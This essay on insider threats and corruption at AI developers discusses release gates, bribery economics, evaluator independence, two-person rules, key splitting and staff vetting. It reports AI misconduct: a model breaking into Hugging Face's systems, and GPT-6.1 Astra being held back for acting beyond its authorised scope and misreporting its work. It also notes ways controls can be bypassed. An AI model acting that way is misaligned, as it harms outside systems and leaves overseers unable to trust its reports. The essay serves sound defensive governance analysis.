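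OpenAI has changed its process since one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions and the board committee may oversee them. If a captured manager decides when these groups get involved, that manager could keep a difficult case from them by treating it as routine. The rules may change again, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

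In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, Google DeepMind committed not to make a model that had reached a dangerous capability level generally available until a corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate. It named several internal councils that might do this. Bribing a majority of a council is harder than bribing one executive, but whoever writes the summary for its members could still mislead them all.

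Testers' independence also depends on where they work in the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In any company, if a tester reports to a product manager, the tester's promotion depends on someone who wants to launch the product.

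Exceptions deserve the most attention because someone who wants a release will look for one. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It now allows itself to argue that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. In 2025, OpenAI reserved a similar right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This argument may be correct, but it also suits staff who want to launch, since they can nearly always point to a rival. As a safeguard, Anthropic requires both the board and the trust to approve the report if the comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision.

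### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

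According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

This is a rare public example of a developer refusing to approve a frontier model for release on safety grounds. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the company was presumably under heavy commercial pressure to have something to launch. The published accounts do not name the person who made the final decision or mention any attempt to influence it.

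The case is weaker evidence about whether the gate would withstand a bribe. Customers would soon have noticed a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait. A fault that harmed only outsiders would not give the sales team a reason to wait. Jain was also describing a near miss, and a more lenient person in the same job could have judged the same results good enough without falsifying anything.

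A high danger rating also does not stop a release by itself. OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The company's rules require stronger safeguards at that level, and someone then has to judge whether those safeguards are sufficient.

### Why honesty has to pay better than the bribe

The economist Jean Tirole analysed a similar problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner employs a worker but cannot see how favourable the worker's conditions are. The worker wants the owner to think conditions are poor, because the owner would then accept less output for the same pay. The owner therefore hires a supervisor, who sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions. The supervisor cannot forge this proof but can hide it, and the worker may pay the supervisor to do so.

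In a release decision, the owner is the company, the supervisor is a tester, and the worker is the team that built the model. Suppose the tester has found proof of a serious fault. Let S be the amount the team would gain from a release, and k the share of a secret payment that is still worth something to the tester after the trouble of hiding it. (Tirole added this cost in later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont.) The most the team can offer is then worth kS to the tester. If the company pays a reward R for proof of a fault, a self-interested tester will report it when

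R + p(F + L) + m ≥ kS

The terms p(F + L) + m are the expected penalty and moral cost from the bribe condition in the section on recruitment.

Suppose the team would gain $6 million in bonuses and share value, and hiding a secret payment uses up half of it. The largest bribe is then worth $3 million to the tester. If the tester has the same expected penalty as the engineer in the earlier example, $1.54 million, the company must offer a reward of at least $1.46 million. If the tester is sure nobody would find out, the reward must be the full $3 million.

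Tirole showed that an owner can set pay so that the supervisor and the worker have nothing to gain from a secret deal. This costs money, so a supervisor who might be corrupt is worth less to the owner than one who is certain to be honest. The owner can save some of that money by giving the worker less to gain. If the company in the example halved the team's gain from the launch to $3 million, the largest bribe would be worth $1.5 million, slightly less than the expected penalty, so the tester would report the fault without any reward.

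Smaller launch bonuses are probably more practical for an AI developer than rewards for finding faults. A company that paid testers $1.46 million for each fault would soon receive a great many fault reports. Tirole assumed that supervisors cannot forge proof, but a tester could run hundreds of unusual tests until the model failed one, then present that chance failure as a danger. A company that does offer rewards should pay only after a second team has reproduced the problem.

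A larger difficulty with applying Tirole's model to an AI developer is that the model assumes the owner wants to know the truth. If the chief executive and the board want the launch as much as the team does, nobody inside the company has a reason to pay for honest reports. The public then needs its own supervisor, which is the main argument for outside auditors.

### Shares before a listing

A tester who owns shares in the company may have a reason to hide a fault even without a bribe. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, this risk has become more pressing because Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public.

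Suppose a tester holds $2.2 million in shares, like the engineer in the earlier example, and finds a serious fault shortly before the listing. A delayed launch would cut the share price by 5%, which would cost the tester $110,000. If the tester keeps quiet and the fault later becomes public, the price would fall by 30%. The following table shows how the choice depends on when the tester can sell. All the percentages are assumptions.

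| When the tester can sell | Chance the fault emerges first | Expected loss from silence | Loss from reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months after listing | 10% | $66,000 | $110,000 | Silence |
| Five years after listing | 60% | $396,000 | $110,000 | Reporting |

Owning more shares strengthens the temptation but doesn't change which choice loses the tester less money, because both losses grow in proportion to the number of shares. A company that wants honest testers should therefore worry about how soon they can sell their shares, as well as how many they own.

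Taking shares away from testers altogether would make them easier to bribe, because they would no longer have shares to forfeit if they were dismissed. A cash bond of the kind Becker and Stigler suggested would also give them something to lose, but its value would not depend on whether a model launched on time.

No public evidence shows that a tester at an AI company has hidden a fault to protect the value of their shares. Such a case would be very hard to detect because the tester would not have made a deal with anyone.

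### Bought approvals at Amazon and DJI, and a false report at Cruise

The closest known case of bought approvals comes from online retail. In September 2020, US prosecutors announced the indictment of six people, alleging that consultants working for independent sellers had paid more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors since 2017. In return, the workers allegedly shared confidential information and reinstated suspended accounts and products, including some suspended after safety complaints. Prosecutors estimated that the sellers gained an unfair advantage worth more than $100 million. Several of the defendants later pleaded guilty.

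According to the indictment, one of the six had taken bribes while he worked in seller support in Hyderabad. When Amazon dismissed him, he lost his access but still knew who might accept money. He became a consultant himself and recruited former colleagues.

The Amazon case is a better guide to small approvals at an AI company, such as restoring a banned customer's account or granting access to a restricted feature, than to the release of a major model. Reinstating a product resembles releasing a model in that an employee decides whether something potentially harmful can reach customers. But Amazon's workers made so many routine decisions that a corrupt one could easily go unnoticed. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and senior people discuss each one.

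In January 2019, the Chinese drone maker DJI announced it had found extensive fraud in its purchasing. Employees had inflated the cost of parts for personal gain, and the company estimated its losses might exceed 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). Chinese media published an internal notice listing 45 people, of whom DJI had referred 16 to the authorities and dismissed 29. According to the notice, some staff used technical requirements as a pretext to exclude honest suppliers, and some suppliers bribed research staff to let poor parts through without proper checks.

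At a robot maker, the engineer who approves a part also protects the people near the robot. A purchasing manager who takes a kickback may intend only to overcharge the company. But if the supplier's brake is also inferior, someone has to arrange for it to pass inspection, and the fraud then puts people at risk.

A company can mislead a regulator without bribery, as Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did in 2023. In October of that year, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

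The Cruise case involved misreporting rather than bribery. Cruise needed regulators' goodwill to keep its cars on the road, so its staff had a reason to present the crash favourably. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. If staff at an AI developer saw its safety reviewers the same way, they too might leave out the worst part of a test result, and investigators would have no payment to trace.

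### The audit experiment in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best evidence on whether hiring auditors differently makes them more honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

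Over two years, the researchers studied 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Technicians who took their own measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors had picked a number that would pass.

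Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Better auditors alone cannot explain the improvement, because many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. The factories also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because their managers realised that they now had to pollute less to get a clean report.

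The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Copying only the cheapest change is therefore risky. If a government assigned auditors at random but never rechecked their work, its auditors might be much less honest than Gujarat's were.

Some parts of the system would be difficult to apply to AI. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again a few days later and compare the result with a legal limit. There is no equivalent limit for deception by a model, and two competent teams may disagree about how to test for it. Gujarat also had many auditors, whereas few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Random assignment would still stop evaluators from winning repeat business by being lenient, but in such a small field they might be lenient in the hope of a job at the developer.

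Rechecking looks easier to transfer. Suppose an evaluator falsifies ten results and a second team repeats a random 20% of all tests. The second team has about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the ten. It would need exactly the same version of the model, because otherwise the evaluator could blame any difference on an update.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and similar access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the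 removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with such access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. A developer with a veto can keep an unwelcome report private without bribing or threatening the evaluator. Reuters also reported, in an article carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

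Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank does not choose its examiners, who work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Even bank examiners can be captured after years in the same building as the people they examine, which is one reason regulators rotate them. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff face a similar risk.

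An evaluator's dependence on AI developers for money is easier to fix than its dependence on them for access to models. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it less vulnerable to losing any one source of income. However, donors cannot give METR access to an unreleased model. According to an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, AI companies had provided both non-public access and computing credits. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may therefore risk losing the access it needs for its next one.

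Anthropic has stricter rules for formal reviews of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers may not have family or romantic ties to its staff. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer since April 2026. The policy also warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A consultancy that earned 80% of its income from AI developers could arguably pass that test, even though a critical review could cost it a lot of business.

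Anthropic also doesn't have to commission these reviews unless the trust asks for one, or a report on a model that largely automates AI research leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's own leaders help decide whether a report meets the second condition, although the board or the trust can also decide that it does.

Governments have also begun to take an interest in auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls for legislation on both auditing and embedded evaluators.

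A legal duty to have an audit, of the kind associated with Illinois's SB 315, would stop developers from avoiding scrutiny altogether. It would do less to prevent lenient audits if developers could still choose and pay their auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. Such a register would make it harder for a discredited auditor to find new clients, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

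Under the Gujarat model, a regulator would assign evaluators from such a register, pay them from a fund that all developers contributed to, and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Developers would object that they might have to open their systems to an organisation they do not trust. The objection has some force, because every evaluator with employee-like access is another insider who could be bribed to soften a report or steal secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

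## Requiring more than one person for sensitive actions

Falsifying results is much riskier for an evaluator who knows that a second team may repeat the tests. A developer can likewise have a second person check its own staff's actions, and can do so before any harm occurs. Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, and the company's systems block the action until everyone required has approved it. Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody controls all of its steps. A company can have one without the other. For example, two engineers with identical powers who approve each other's requests satisfy multi-party authorisation but not separation of duties.

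Anthropic argued in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) that "two-party control" should cover all the systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It compared this to a vault that takes two people with two keys to open. It wrote that major technology companies already used such controls widely to reduce insider risk, and that AI start-ups without large resources could adopt them too.

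### Reading model weights

In May 2025 Anthropic described how its own system handles an employee who needs access to model weights:

1. The employee proves their identity with a physical security key.
2. They give a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorises it at the time of the request.
4. The system grants access for a limited period, which ends automatically.

The physical key protects against stolen passwords. The approver can check the written reason, and investigators can compare it with what the employee later did. The time limit matters for bribery because a recruiter may win someone over long after the company first trusted them. An engineer who had a good reason to read the weights in March but takes a bribe in June has to make a new request.

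The approver sees the request but usually not what the person does with the access. An engineer who asks for access to fix a fault could fix it and also copy part of the weights file. Approval therefore works best when it grants access only through a narrow interface that makes copying difficult. RAND treats making a full copy of the weights as a separate decision. At SL3, its security level for stopping insiders and criminal groups, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each copying operation and set the number of copies in advance.

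Separation of duties also requires that whoever maintains the list of approvers be unable to request or approve access. Otherwise a bribed administrator could add an accomplice to the list, get the accomplice's approval, and then remove them.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a similar system, in which staff request access through a tool called AccessManager. The tool uses an AI model to suggest the narrowest suitable role. People check the suggestion, and several must approve the request if the policy for that role requires it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* mentions multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights and for changes to infrastructure. Whoever writes the policy for each role decides when a second person must approve a request, so changes to the policy need a second approver too.

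These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check little of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has redactions, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about the company's current protections. That is reasonable, but this kind of secrecy keeps the public from knowing how often an approver at any developer has refused a request.

### Changing production code or a system prompt

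Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* is the most detailed published account of how a large company stops an engineer from changing the software it runs alone. It covers services on Borg, the system that runs software across Google's data centres. A change goes through four steps.

1. An engineer submits the change to a central store of source code, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. The owners of the affected system must also agree.
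2. A locked-down build service turns the source code into a program. It signs a record, known as provenance, which lists the sources, the settings and a hash of the finished program.
3. Before Borg starts the program, an automatic check compares the record with the security policy for that service. If the program fails, Borg does not start it or issue the certificate it needs to identify itself to other services.
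4. After the program starts, the system checks at least once a day that it still complies.

Code review alone would not stop a bribed engineer from getting an innocent change approved and then installing a different program. The signed record closes this gap, because the check would show that the program did not come from the reviewed code.

The same process can protect a system prompt if the company treats the prompt as part of the program's configuration. Google requires configuration changes to go through the same review as code. Such a review might have blocked the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025. If the service fetches its prompt from a database while running, someone could edit the database after the review, so the service would also have to reject any prompt without a valid signature from the review system.

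Google turned the main ideas of its system into an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA. Its build levels describe how far a user can trust the record of how a program was built. At level 1 the record exists, at level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 the service also isolates each build so that the person who started it cannot forge the record. Anthropic reports using SLSA to verify signatures in its build process, and RAND recommends level 3 for all software at SL4. However, the build levels do not require a second person to review the source code. If two corrupt engineers approved a backdoor, the record would accurately show that the program contains the code they approved.

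A signed record also depends on the honesty of whoever controls the build service. Reproducible builds reduce this dependence. The company removes anything that makes two builds of the same code differ, such as the time of the build, so that a second team can build the program on its own machines and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with one of the builds. The method works better for the software around a model than for its weights, because training is hard to repeat exactly.

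*The Chromium Chronicle #23* (Mukherjee, 2021) describes how the team behind Google's Chrome browser aims to use signed build records to prevent any single person from compromising a build without detection. Developers can also publish such records in a log that reveals any later alteration. According to transparency.dev, this lets other people discover a falsified release and discourages insiders from attempting one. A robot maker could log its firmware this way, and each robot could refuse any update missing from the log.

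These controls fit finished products better than research. Google says that some work does not suit human review before deployment, such as the iterative development of machine-learning code. A researcher may change a training script twenty times in a day, and approving each version would take most of a colleague's time. Google mentions alternative controls for such cases but does not describe them. This is a serious gap for an AI developer, since an insider could use a training script to give a model a secret loyalty. A practical compromise is to let researchers experiment freely on small models but require a second person's approval before a script is run on the model that the company intends to release.

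Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects its weights. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams own the most critical parts. The company also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which may leave human reviewers more time for difficult ones. But if a developer counted an AI model as one of two approvers, a single bribed engineer would again be the only person involved. That engineer could try many versions of a malicious change until the model approved one.

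### Emergency access and keys with several holders

Every such system needs an exception for emergencies. If a service fails at night, waiting for a reviewer to wake up could be expensive or dangerous. Google lets a developer override the check by setting an emergency flag and giving a reason. The system then saves a copy of the code and alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service.

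In Google's procedure, other people learn of the override as it happens but do not have to agree to it first. This makes sense for restoring a failed service, where a mistake is usually reversible, but not for reading weights, because an alert cannot recover weights that a thief has already copied. Emergencies also rarely require anyone to read weights. A developer could therefore let one engineer return a service to an earlier, approved version, and require two people for everything else.

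Under the stricter rule, the engineer on duty describes the fault, and a second engineer from another team independently confirms that it is real before approving access. The check has to be independent because a bribed colleague could cause an outage to create an excuse for emergency access. The access lasts an hour, and the system records every command. The next day, a security reviewer compares the commands with the stated reason, and any new code is removed unless it passes an ordinary review.

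Some powers depend on a cryptographic key rather than an account, such as the power to sign a robot's firmware or decrypt a set of weights. A company can divide such a key so that no one holder can use it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 42. The company picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

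y = 42 + 5x

The company gives one holder the point (1, 47), another (2, 52) and a third (3, 57). Any two of them can draw a line through their points and find the secret, 42, where the line crosses the vertical axis. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret's size. To require three holders, the company uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

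The number of holders affects security and convenience. In the table, each holder is assumed to be unreachable 10% of the time and to have a 0.5% chance of being corruptible, independently of the others.

| Rule | Enough holders are reachable | Enough holders are corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two holders | 81% | 0.0025% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.0075% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.00012% |

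The three-of-five rule is better than the other two on both counts, though it requires five people to store their shares safely. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, uses a similar rule for the key at the top of that system. At least three of seven trusted outsiders must take part before staff can use the key.

Once the holders combine their shares, the complete key exists on some machine, and whoever controls that machine could keep a copy. A developer can avoid this with threshold signatures, where each holder's device produces part of a signature and nobody assembles the key. Threshold signatures need more complicated software, which could have its own faults.

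### How much a second person helps

As in the earlier example on access to weights, suppose each of n people is corruptible with an independent probability q. The chance that at least one of them is corruptible is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the system requires two people to act together, an outsider needs at least two corruptible people, and the chance that they exist is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

The last term removes the cases in which exactly one person is corruptible. The table assumes q = 0.5%, since nobody has measured this probability for AI staff.

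| People with access | At least one is corruptible | At least two are corruptible |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% |

Cutting access from 200 people to 20 reduces the risk of compromise by a factor of about seven if one corrupt person is enough, and by a factor of nearly 60 if it takes two. A company that both cuts access and requires two people lowers the risk from 63% to 0.45%, a far bigger reduction than either measure gives alone.

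The calculation also shows the value of separating duties. Suppose the company adds ten approvers, and all 30 people can both request and approve access. The chance that at least two are corruptible rises to 1.0%. If the original 20 can only make requests and the new ten can only approve them, an outsider needs one corruptible person in each group. The chance of that is 0.47%, almost the same as before the ten were added.

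Requiring a second person also makes bribery more expensive. In the earlier example, the smallest bribe that would tempt an engineer was $1.54 million, so two such engineers would cost $3.08 million. Each would also worry that the other might confess. If that risk doubled the chance of detection to 0.6, each would want $3.08 million, and the total would be $6.15 million. An OC4 operation, with a budget of up to $10 million, could still afford it.

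All of these figures assume that one person's corruption is independent of another's, which is often false. A recruiter who has won over one engineer can ask which colleagues are in debt or angry about their pay. In the Amazon case, prosecutors alleged that a dismissed worker recruited his former colleagues. If a lone corrupt person among the 20 has a 20% chance of winning over a colleague, the chance of a corrupt pair rises from 0.45% to 2.3%.

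A shared manager can have a similar effect. If there is a 1% chance that a corrupt manager can get two of the 20 employees to do as they are told, the chance of a successful pair rises to 1.4%, about three times the original figure. The two may not know they are doing anything wrong.

Members of the same team may share a grievance. In 1984, two Sikh bodyguards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, shot her dead a few months after the army had stormed Sikhism's holiest temple. Because their anger had the same source, the guards offered much less protection against each other than a calculation that assumed independence would suggest. At an AI developer, a reorganisation that angered a whole team might have a milder effect of the same kind. Choosing the second approver from another team, with a different manager and preferably in a different office, makes the assumption of independence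 more realistic.

### The dispute over how many people need access

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers cut the number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others said that such a cut would not be necessary, feasible or justified.

The arithmetic seems to favour the first group, but only if q is as high as 0.5%. If q is 0.05%, a company with 200 people and a two-person rule has a 0.47% chance of having a corruptible pair, about the same as a company with 20 people at the higher rate. Part of the dispute may therefore be about how easy a typical employee is to corrupt. That also depends on the attacker. A state willing to threaten families can raise q for everyone, and it needs to find only the most vulnerable people on the list. Developers that fear states therefore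 have a good reason to choose the smaller number of people.

The other part of the dispute concerns the burden on research. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals need full access to the weights. If only 20 people may use these tools, everyone else has to wait for one of the 20 or do without. This could slow safety research too, because finding a backdoor may require examining the weights closely.

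RAND tries to reduce the conflict by setting a separate limit for each kind of access. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody has permanent access. These limits seem a reasonable compromise, since the largest group can extract the least data. But a developer would have to rebuild some of its research tools to fit the restricted interface, and RAND's experts disagreed about how strict SL3 should be.

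### Experiments on pairs and rotation

Anti-corruption guides often recommend adding a second decision-maker, which they call the "four-eyes principle". Experiments on it have had discouraging results. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) describes a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich, who played for money over ten rounds with the same partners. In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and do the briber a favour, or accept it and do nothing in return. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber and cost the official 4 and outsiders 24.

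In some groups a single official decided, and in others two officials had to agree on both choices. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the corrupt deal failed, so either official could block it.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, they succeeded 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each decided independently, with a 25% chance of going along, about 6% of deals would have succeeded. Schikora attributes the result to pairs being better at working out that they could earn more over ten rounds by returning favours to keep the bribes coming. Bribers also sent more money, on average, when the officials had to share it.

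However, the rate for lone officials doesn't measure only honesty, because a deal also failed when an official took the bribe and gave nothing in return. So pairs may not have been less honest than lone officials. They still did worse in the way that matters to a company, because a corrupt engineer who delivers what the briber wants does more harm than one who cheats the briber.

The Munich experiment also left out much of what makes the rule useful in a company. The officials could not report a bribe and faced no risk of being caught. Both heard about each offer at the same time, so neither had to raise it with the other. At an AI developer, a bribed engineer usually has to approach a colleague, who may report them to security. But the officials were anonymous to each other, and real colleagues who trust each other might collude more easily.

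Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four eyes principle to the briber's side. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. This result is more relevant to a customer or supplier whose own staff must approve payments jointly than to two engineers at a developer. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, mentions a third experiment, by Frank and colleagues, that found more corruption under the rule, as Schikora's did.

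An experiment on lying suggests why pairs can behave badly. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had one player roll a die in private and report the result to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros. If not, they earned nothing. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match about 82% of the time. The rate was about 55% when one person made both rolls alone, and about 42% when lying benefited only the partner.

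People lied most when lying helped both themselves and a partner. Two engineers who share a launch bonus and must approve each other's work are in a similar position. A second approver who gains nothing from the launch should be more reliable, though a dice game played for a few euros is weak evidence about how people act when they risk prison. The gender of the pair may also matter. *Gender Differences in Honesty* reports another die-rolling experiment, in which all-male and mixed pairs lied more than all-female pairs.

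Changing the pairs regularly is more promising. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink compared the fixed pairs of his earlier bribery game with pairs that changed at random after every round. Rotation reduced bribes by almost half and cut the number of harmful decisions by about two-thirds. Officials had less reason to return a favour to a briber they might never meet again, and bribers had less reason to expect one.

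Rotation in that experiment separated officials from bribers. A developer can also use it to separate approvers from the people who make requests, by having the system assign each approver at random. If two of 20 people are corrupt and one makes a request, the other has only a 1 in 19 chance of being assigned to approve it. But if the requester can withdraw the request and try again, the chance of getting the other within 13 attempts is about even. The system should therefore keep the same approver for a repeated request and flag anyone who withdraws several. Another drawback of random assignment is that an approver from an unrelated project may not understand the request well enough to see what is wrong with it.

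### How the rule fails, and what it costs to fix

Adding people can also make a system less safe, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He wrote about guards at nuclear sites, so his argument applies to AI developers by analogy. Each extra guard is another person who might turn against the site. Guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully themselves. Managers who believe the extra guards have made the site safer may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

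The second of these effects can cancel out the benefit of another reviewer. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 70% of malicious changes, but when there are two, each relies on the other and catches only 40%. Together they catch 64%, slightly less than the one careful reviewer caught alone.

Approvers also stop reading when they have too much to approve. Someone who receives 40 requests a day and spends ten minutes on each needs almost seven hours. Better tools can remove the need for routine requests, but engineers have to spend time building them. The company can also plant improper requests to see who approves them. An approver who reads only half of the requests has about a 3% chance of catching all five if five are planted. Some staff will resent these tests, and the security team has to make sure that a planted change never reaches customers.

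At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to weights. This gives other staff time to see and block the change, so an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers cannot get a malicious change approved overnight. However, genuine repairs to that code must also wait at least a day.

A two-person rule gives little protection if one administrator can switch it off. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass the rule, whether through a "force submit" button, direct access to the files or a known software fault. Google partly addresses this by treating each service's security policy as code, so that weakening the policy also requires a review. It still lets some services opt out of the check at deployment if they can justify it. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its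 next steps. If a company removes every bypass and the approval system then breaks, it may be locked out of its own servers, so it needs a recovery key that several people hold, and staff have to practise using it.

Emergency access tends to become routine because it is faster. An engineer who uses it for a real outage in January may use it for a tight deadline in March, and by summer the security team may be ignoring the alerts. A bribed engineer's override would then look like all the others. The company can set a monthly limit for each team and require a senior manager to explain any excess, but some engineers would then hesitate during a real outage. A second approver on duty at all hours would remove much of the temptation. A week has 168 hours, so covering the post takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At the $385,000 salary assumed earlier, that would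 cost about $1.9 million a year, though staff who already work nights could do the job for less.

The hardest case is an executive who can direct both approvers. If the head of research wants a copy of the weights and both approvers work in the research department, the system will record two approvals for one person's decision. RAND's requirement that an executive approve each copy does not solve this if the other approvers report to that executive. At least one approver should therefore report to a different senior manager or, for the most sensitive actions, to a board committee that alone can dismiss that approver.

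RAND includes a weaker version of this remedy at SL4, where the security team has the power to put security ahead of other departments' wishes. An independent approver could hold up legitimate work through caution or poor judgement, and the company would have to pay for someone with enough technical knowledge to understand each request. A chief executive who chooses the board's members might still get their way, but would have to involve several more people, including some who do not depend on the chief executive for promotion. Any of these people could refuse or tell someone outside the company.

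## Screening, monitoring and ways to report a colleague

Requiring two approvers gives little protection if both are corrupt, or if one notices something odd and keeps quiet. Developers therefore also vet the people they give access to, monitor how staff use that access, and ask colleagues to report anything suspicious.

### What background checks can find

An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past employment. For a government security clearance, investigators also look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media activity. They take fingerprints and may use a polygraph, which records signs of stress, such as a faster pulse, while someone answers questions. False statements can bring legal penalties, so applicants have more reason to be truthful than on a company's own form.

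*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting this system for private AI developers. It argues that commercial checks cannot find contact with a foreign intelligence service or debts that expose someone to blackmail. A government could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or run selected parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

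The experts who helped set the paper's priorities ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not rank it among the ten most important measures. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, but their disclosed interests concern testing and auditing more than vetting.

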